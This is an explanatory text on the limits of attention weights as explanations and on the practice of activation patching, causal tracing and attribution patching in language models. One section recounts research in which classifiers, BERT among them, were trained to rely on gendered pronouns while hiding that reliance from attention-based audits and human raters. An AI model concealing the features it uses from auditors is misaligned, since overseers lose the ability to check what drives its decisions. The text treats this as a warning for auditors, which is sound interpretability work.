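In the fourth test, they addressed their own objection by training a complete second model, an adversary, to reproduce the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.615 scored 0.905, slightly above the original model. They then used the adversary's weights in the diagnostic too. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

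| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent classifier, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent classifier, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
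| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent classifier's weights than with weights it learned itself. It mostly did much worse with the adversary's weights, and on SST and IMDB it did worse with them than with equal weights. This reply therefore refutes the claim that learned attention is arbitrary. It does not refute the finding that weights rank words poorly by their effect on a recurrent classifier's output. It also strengthens the argument that weights are not unique, because the adversaries are real trained models that make nearly the same predictions with different weights.

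The diagnostic shows that the highlighted words are useful to another network, but the original classifier may have relied on something else. The weights may even encode the answer themselves. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) let a classifier attend only to the first five words of a film review and to four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which they added to every review. The network that computed the weights took the whole review as input. In one version of the model, it put 68% of the weight on "A" for positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" for negative ones, so the later layers could classify a review by which letters had most of the weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter's weights also came from a network that processed the whole text, so they could be useful partly because they encode the answer.

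### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries only had to differ from another model. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep attention away from particular words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when these words get half of the attention and 0.01 when they get 1%.

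In one task, researchers labelled short biographies as male or female purely from the pronouns, then trained classifiers to predict the labels. A recurrent classifier reached 100% accuracy with 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, accuracy stayed at 100% while that attention fell almost to zero. A classifier trained on biographies without gendered pronouns reached only 63.3% accuracy, so the penalised classifier must have been using the pronouns.

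The method also worked on BERT, which makes its prediction from a classification token. Pruthi and colleagues penalised that token's attention to the pronouns, and the largest weight on them in any head fell from 99.7% to below 0.001%, with accuracy at 99.9%. An auditor who checked the token's attention head by head would have found no sign that the model used the pronouns.

They then tested whether manipulated attention would mislead people. Three graduate students looked at predictions of whether a person was a physician or a surgeon, with words highlighted according to attention. The researchers had selected the data so that gender helped to predict the occupation. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention, although the predictions were about as accurate. On a scale from 1 to 4, the students rated the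 manipulated highlights 2.67 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals.

The classifiers got around the penalty in at least two ways. Recurrent ones moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, one of these classifiers still labelled over 99% of biographies correctly. A simpler classifier, which couldn't move information between words, gave the pronouns much longer vectors, which made up for their tiny weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector could reveal the second workaround but not the first.

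The training objective for these classifiers rewarded concealment, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces misleading attention. The result matters most to auditors, because a developer could pass an audit based on attention maps with a model that uses the words the audit was meant to rule out.

### Bracket languages

Transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same task can also learn very different attention patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The textbook solution adds each opening bracket to a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. One would therefore expect attention to concentrate on the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

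Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a pattern. They assumed that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. What the second layer then needs is for every matched pair to cancel, because a closed pair has no bearing on what comes next. If s is the attention score of a bracket and v its value vector, the condition is

e^(s_open) v_open + e^(s_close) v_close = 0

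The denominator of the softmax drops out because the model normalises the sum afterwards. The pair must cancel whichever bracket the model is reading from, so the difference between s_open and s_close must be the same for every such bracket. Many attention patterns satisfy this, including one that gives every position equal weight. The scores are then equal, and v_close only has to be the negative of v_open. After "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, "[" remains, and the later part of the network can compute that the next closing bracket must be "]". Models that Wen and colleagues trained with equal attention throughout were more than 99% accurate.

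They also trained small models with one head per layer in the usual way, from 40 random starting points. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most patterns did not look like a stack. To compare two models, the researchers summed the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. The average was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. In one more constrained design, where they fixed the first layer's output by hand, the average fell to 0.24, so the variation depends on how much freedom the model has.

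The objection that Jain and Wallace chose attention weights freely doesn't apply here, because a trained model produced each pattern. But each pattern comes from a different model, whose value vectors fit it. Within one model, the pattern may still be essential to the computation, and scrambling it could ruin the output. Even so, we can't infer the procedure a model follows from one head's pattern. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that inspect a single part in isolation, and say that their criticism doesn't contradict research on whole circuits.

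### Blocking attention between positions

In a transformer with many layers, an analyst can use attention knockout to test one link between two positions at a time. The analyst sets the attention score between the positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight between them zero. The other weights from the same position grow so that they still sum to one, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

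Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used knockouts on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token placed before both. The researchers paired every name with another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description on 66.9% of 320 such questions.

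Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut this rate to 16.2%. On questions with the original names, accuracy was 90.0% with the block and 90.3% without it. The effect was as large on two kinds of question that the researchers had not used to choose the layers, where the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. These results are good evidence that the model uses this attention to retrieve the name.

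The controls show that the attention weights alone would have been misleading. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question, while their own names received only 12.3% even in the layers where that share was largest. Yet blocking attention from the markers to the question in layers 14 to 17 made almost no difference. The text that the question was about received 32.6% of the markers' attention in the last layer, but blocking their attention to it in all 28 layers also made almost no difference.

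A null result like this shows only that Laya can do without the direct link between the text and the markers. Laya still needs the text to answer questions about it, but the information can reach the markers through other tokens, or through two further layers that come after these 28 and mix all the tokens.

Khan and colleagues also compared attention with causal effect. Across 13 overlapping windows of four layers, average attention to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. Across the 448 individual heads, attention to names had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of replacing the head's whole output with an average.

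Attention therefore identified the right layers fairly well but not the right heads. The two figures are not quite comparable, because replacing a head's output removes everything the head does, including whatever it reads from other tokens. Many heads also contributed, and replacing any single one changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, so a head could read the name without being necessary. The 0.73 is also less certain because the windows overlap.

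### Moving attention and watching behaviour

An analyst can also add attention instead of removing it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help language models carry context forward. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. The absolute change was small, such as from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

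Performance did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or in the smaller of two LLaMA models. In the larger LLaMA model, performance fell by up to 5 percentage points, but this result comes from two runs. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at long ones, with a net effect close to zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than causing it.

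The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. It measured the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. A model may also depend on its existing attention to commas without benefiting from more. Removing that attention would be a more direct test.

In their second argument, Dangal and Shakya compare models to test whether a steeper fall in attention with distance goes with worse recall of a fact stated earlier. Average attention falls with distance in all the models. Between 5 and 80 tokens, it dropped by 90% in the smaller LLaMA model and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. LLaMA recalled the right name in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%. The paper presents this as the opposite of what attention would predict, but the model with the steeper drop did have the worse recall. The results within each model are better evidence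 for the paper's argument, since recall improved with distance while attention declined. However, the facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

### An elliptic-curve model

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with patching effects at each position in the input. The model is a two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, by their rank, which is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order. Its input is a sequence of 128 numbers computed from the curve, and the numbers at prime positions determine all the others. The model distinguishes rank 0 from rank 1 with about 99% accuracy.

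The attention patterns were broadly right. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads from 50 trained models, prime positions received more attention than composite ones. To see which primes mattered, Konda patched activations between pairs of curves with different ranks, one position at a time. The effect of each patch is the share of the difference between the two outputs that it restores.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention in one first-layer head |
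|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received under 1% of the attention in this head. Position 11 received the most attention of those listed but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Position 13 ranked high on both measures. Konda calls the mismatch a dissociation between attention and causality, and cites Jain and Wallace.

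The attention figures and the patching effects disagree, but the attention figures aren't necessarily the ones in error. They come from only one of the layer's four heads, and another head may well attend to position 31. Even the largest patching effect restores only 3.4% of the difference. Konda also found that the most informative neuron weights the primes almost exactly in proportion to log(p)/p, as a known formula for estimating the rank does. That formula gives 11 about twice the weight of 31, which fits the attention figures better than the patching effects.

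### Attention patterns as a source of hypotheses

Kadem and Zheng share the common view that attention weights carry a partial signal and help researchers decide what to test. Few researchers now defend the weights as complete explanations. The evidence supports the partial-signal view. In Serrano and Smith's tests, the most-attended sentences mattered more often than random ones, and the heads Konda studied picked out the primes. In the IOI task, the name mover heads attend to the name they copy, and interventions confirmed their role.

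Before running their experiments, Khan and colleagues predicted that Laya would read the names in the first third of the network. Attention to names was highest in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20, and the knockouts with the largest effects covered layers 14 to 19. An analyst who started from the attention weights would have tested two layers unnecessarily but would have come much closer to the right layers than the researchers' prediction did.

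Using attention to rule components out is riskier. Someone who patched only the positions with high weights in Konda's table would never have tested position 31, and someone who chose Laya's heads by their attention to names would have done no better than chance. In a model as small as GPT-2 small, an analyst can intervene on every head and then use the attention patterns to interpret the heads that matter.

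## Setting up an activation patching experiment

To intervene on every head, a researcher repeats one small experiment 144 times and changes only the head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, break the experiment into steps, which look like this for the IOI task:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt that differ as little as possible. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John".
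2. Choose a component and a token position, such as the output of head 9.9 at the final word.
3. Choose a direction. Denoising puts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. Noising puts corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt.
4. Choose a metric and keep it the same throughout. Here it is the logit difference, which stays "Mary" minus "John" even on the corrupted prompt.
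5. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations and the metric.
6. Replace the chosen activation during a third run, and record the metric again.
7. Repeat step 6 for each component, and repeat the whole experiment on many pairs of prompts.

### The recovery score

Researchers usually rescale the result so that they can compare it across prompts:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

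Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −2.5 on the corrupted prompt, and 0.5 when a clean activation replaces the corrupted one. The recovery score is (0.5 + 2.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 3 / 6 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards "John". In a noising experiment, the score starts at 1, and patching an important component lowers it.

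The score does not show the size of the gap between the two prompts, and pairs with small gaps can dominate an average. Suppose a patch restores 3 units of a 6-unit gap on one pair of prompts, and all of a 0.5-unit gap on another. The two scores average 0.75, but the patch restored only 3.5 of 6.5 units, or 0.54. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) average per-prompt scores, which would give these two pairs equal weight.

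### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with the same sentence in Italian locates components that handle the language. A component that only recognises that a place name should come next behaves the same way on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the model depends on it.

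The choice of which name to change affects which heads the experiment detects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and detected only one of the three name mover heads using the logit difference. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, almost every combination of methods detected all three.

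Adding noise to the embeddings instead of swapping a token avoids the need for a second prompt of the same length, but it may put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the IOI task. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average weight of 0.58 to the right name. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, as expected. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' value vectors gave a recovery score of 1.04 with swapped names but only 0.49 with noise.

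The choice of corruption also affected a well-known result about factual recall. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped tokens. In some arithmetic tasks, however, swaps gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, but they do not conclude that the noise results are wrong. Noise also has to be strong enough, because slightly below the usual level the model can recover the right answer without patching.

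### Choosing the component and the direction

Patching the residual stream at one layer and position replaces everything earlier layers have written there, while patching one head's output replaces only that head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts. Path patching is even more specific because it sends the replaced activation to only one chosen later component, while the others receive the original. It can show whether a head acts through a later head, or acts directly on the output while the later head amplifies the signal.

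Their invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how the two directions can give different results. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. In the noising direction, corrupting either the head or the neuron stops the model from producing "Prize". In the denoising direction, restoring the neuron recovers the answer, but restoring only the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

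Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. They estimate different quantities because the rest of the network is in a different state in each case.

Patching can give a null result even when the component carries the relevant information. In the example, the head carries the word "Nobel", but restoring the head leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on patching for non-experts, wrongly states that if the output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

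### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation is a patch into the clean run that removes a component's information. The replacement value determines what the researcher removes. Suppose an MLP layer adds 2.0 to the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" on "The Eiffel Tower is in", 0.5 on an average text, and −1.5 on "The Colosseum is in". If later layers do not respond to the change, the three common ablations have these effects:

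| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the layer writes, including what it writes on every text | 2.0 |
| Mean | The layer's average activation over a dataset | What distinguishes this prompt from the average text | 1.5 |
| Resample | The layer's activation on the Colosseum prompt | What distinguishes the two prompts | 3.5 |

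Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly better justified than zero ablation, since zero is an arbitrary activation value. They generally prefer resample ablation, another name for noising. It lets the researcher choose which information to change, and it tends to keep activations closer to their normal range.

### Choosing the metric

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit difference changes roughly by the sum of the contributions, but probabilities do not add up this way. Raising a token's logit by 2 can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 50% to 88%. In the worked example above, if the model chose only between the two names, the probability of "Mary" would be 97% on the clean prompt, 8% on the corrupted one and 62% after the patch. The recovery score computed from these probabilities would be 0.61 instead of 0.5.

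Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the right name. On Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, just short of their threshold for detection, but they did detect the head when they measured logit difference instead.

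In the factual prompts, the choice of metric changed which token appeared important. When Zhang and Nanda swapped tokens and measured probability, the summed MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at the middle tokens. When they used the logit difference instead, the ratio was only 1.22.

The logit difference can also be misleading, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a recovery. If a patch made "Mary" and "John" equally likely, the logit difference would rise from −2.5 to 0, for a recovery score of 0.42. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Accuracy is a poor guide when searching for components, because it changes only when a patch has enough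 effect to change the model's answer.

### Patching one layer or several

Restoring a single MLP layer often has little effect, so researchers sometimes restore several adjacent layers together. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring 3, 5 and 10 adjacent layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may jointly produce an effect that none of them produces alone, and restoring them all keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them.

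On a plot with ten-layer windows, a point labelled "layer 15" shows the effect of patching roughly layers 10 to 19 together. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Causal tracing of factual recall

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of these choices. It studies how GPT-2 XL completes statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and restored clean activations at different layers and positions, a procedure they called causal tracing. This is a denoising experiment with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

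Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, a little under half. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, which indicates that the early information reaches the answer through later MLP layers. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce a similar change.

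Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject, and that any one of these layers could hold any fact. They tested this by editing the model with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k, the neuron activations for a subject, into a value v = Wk. To insert a new fact, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix:

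Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so that Ŵk* = v*

Here k* is the subject's key, C measures how keys vary over ordinary text, and Λ is the error v* − Wk* multiplied by a scaling factor. This formula inserts the new pair while changing the others as little as possible.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on nearly all edited prompts and on 96.4% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still gave the right answer a higher probability than the new one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits to the middle layers generalised best, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

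### Why the traced layer did not predict the best edit

The agreement was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. If tracing locates the stored fact, an edit to layer 6 should work best for facts with large tracing effects in that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success in layer 6 was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

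ROME's success varied little, averaging above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This pattern probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But they also found no useful relationship between tracing effects and editing success when they used other editing methods or measures. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is the task most like tracing. Tracing effects never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

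Later results mostly agree. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing one well-chosen layer for every fact works nearly as well as finding the best layer for each. On one dataset, edits to GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with layers chosen by causal tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings, and the peak moved between layers 12, 16 and 20, although rephrasing a question presumably doesn't change where the model stores the fact. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.

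### Restoring an answer and storing a fact

A successful patch shows that the restored activation, together with the rest of the corrupted run, carries enough information to bring back the answer. At the last subject token, that information could be "Seattle" or a fuller description of the Space Needle from which later layers retrieve the city. Even if it is "Seattle", earlier layers may have written it. Saying that the model stores the fact there is a claim about weights, which tracing does not test because it replaces only activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses activation patching to find where information takes effect, and interventions on parameters to find its source.

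Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing on similar grounds. They think it is informative about where activations carry a fact, which is a separate question from where an edit would best change it. Because layers add to a shared residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others have added. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Park and Jo found the same early-to-middle MLP site at this token in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose the layers to edit by trial.

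A successful edit does not establish where a model stores something either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and optimised the edit. This edit worked about as well as training the full model for truthfulness, but optimised edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective. Editing a single head was also as effective for 5 of the 24 heads they sampled at random.

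Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can still guide editing if it does more than measure effects on the output. To change which sport a model associates with an athlete, they looked for the MLP layers where the sport first becomes readable from the athlete's name. Fine-tuning only those layers produced edits that held up better when they asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the old facts. Fine-tuning layers chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. This supports choosing which layers to edit by finding where the model looks up a fact, though it doesn't show that only those layers store the fact.

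### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and position. On a 15-token prompt, patching each head of GPT-2 small at each position takes 2,160 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and a single backward pass, the computation that yields gradients:

estimated effect = ∇M · δ, where δ = a′ − a

Here a is the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ is its replacement, and ∇M is the gradient of the metric with respect to a. The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose the activation is a single number that changes from 1 to 3, and the metric is M = a². The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

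Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to non-linear operations in the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the component itself. The curvature of the whole network from that point on was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

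corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. In the example H is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 8. Software can compute this term without building the full matrix, using a second backward pass for each component.

Zhang and Wang measured the remaining error by averaging it over the five components with the largest true effects and dividing by the range of true effects. They also tried splitting δ into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

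| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A single correction made the approximation less accurate on Pythia-410M because the change in activation was too large. On factual recall, the errors remained large even after five steps, so exact patching is still needed to conclude where a model recalls a fact.

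The correction is most useful where attribution patching badly misjudges a few heads. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, and suggest flagging estimates that score above 0.3 as unreliable. Head 4.11 scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

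### What to report with a patching plot

A reader needs the following information to interpret a patching plot:

- The model, the number of prompt pairs, and at least one full pair with the differing tokens marked.
- The method of corruption, including the strength of any noise, and what both prompts have in common.
- The component and token position, the number of layers per patch, and whether all later components received the change or only one.
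- The direction of the patch or, for an ablation, the replacement value.
- The metric, including the wrong answer used for a logit difference, and its unscaled values on the clean and corrupted prompts.
- The formula for any recovery score, and whether the researcher averaged before or after dividing.
- Whether the effects are exact or come from attribution patching and, if they are estimates, how many the researcher checked exactly.
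- The spread across prompts, the number of components tested, and the threshold for calling one important.

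## Interpreting a patching effect when components interact

Noising and denoising can give very different numbers for the same head, even with the same prompts and metric. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Restoring its clean output in corrupted runs raised the logit difference by an average of 2.58, while putting its corrupted output into clean runs lowered it by only 0.29. The gap between these figures is an interaction effect, the part of a patching effect that depends on the activations in the rest of the network.

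### The four runs behind a patching effect

Patching a component in both directions involves four runs:

| Run | Prompt | Output of the patched component |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean |
| Noised | clean | corrupted |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted |

If each name stands for the metric in that run, the three effects are:

PIE = denoised − corrupted

NIE = clean − noised

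INT = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

PIE is the pure indirect effect, NIE the natural indirect effect and INT the interaction. When PIE and INT are added, the denoised and corrupted terms cancel and leave clean − noised, so

NIE = PIE + INT

INT is the change in a component's effect when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. For head 9.9, INT is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. Patching in both directions provides the four numbers needed to compute it.

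Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer. The residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output through non-linear operations, so their effects on the result can't be cleanly separated.

The names can cause confusion because Pearl's original natural indirect effect (NIE), which keeps the rest of the system in its baseline state, is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. They follow a later convention from epidemiology, so it is safer to check which runs a paper compared than to rely on the abbreviation.

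### Necessary and redundant components

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In an AND case, the model needs both the component and something else that the corruption removes. In an OR case, either one is enough.

| | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| OR | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

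The necessary component in the AND case has the largest possible effect under noising and none under denoising. The redundant component in the OR case shows the reverse. A researcher who patched in only one direction would conclude that one of the two components does nothing.

An automated search that denoises components one at a time can also miss a component, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains for the AND case. Restoring the first of the two components changes nothing, so the search leaves it out of the circuit but keeps it restored. Restoring the second then brings back the answer, so the search includes only the second.

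Heads in the IOI circuit show both patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt had the same template but unrelated names. The ranks below are out of all 144 heads, with the most helpful first.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
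| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Heads 8.6, 5.5 and 3.0 help the model find the repeated name and turn attention away from it. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers cannot copy the right answer. Restoring a name mover works well because its clean output already carries "Mary". When a name mover is noised in a clean run, other heads compensate. Ranked by noising, head 9.6 is even among the three most harmful heads in the model, although it copies the right answer.

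The sign of INT doesn't identify a component's role. Head 10.7 has a positive INT, like the heads in an AND relation, but it lowers the score of the right name in both directions, and lowers it slightly less when the rest of the circuit is working. The effects also vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE was larger than its average.

### Why similar prompts give similar answers

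How much the direction matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Larger models had lower correlations on IOI and Greater-Than, with GPT-2 medium at 0.15 on IOI and GPT-2 XL at 0.10 on Greater-Than.

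The mathematics explains why close prompts agree. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_B the difference in everything that bypasses the component. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, averaged over the region between the four runs. Suppose the metric is simply the component's value times the bypass's value. If both values change by 2, INT is 4, and if both change by 1, INT is 1. Halving both differences therefore cuts the interaction to a quarter. If the later layers only add the two contributions together, H̄ is zero, and there is no interaction however far apart the prompts are.

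Very similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism, so they are not always the better choice. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With unrelated names, the heads show up because of the interaction, and noising ranks one of them second.

Researchers often check patching methods on transformers built with Tracr, a program that translates a known algorithm into a network's weights, because they then know the right answer. These compiled models have few interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them and found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and most operations add their effects. A method that finds the right components in these models has therefore hardly been tested on interactions,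 which are common in trained models.

### Removing several components at once

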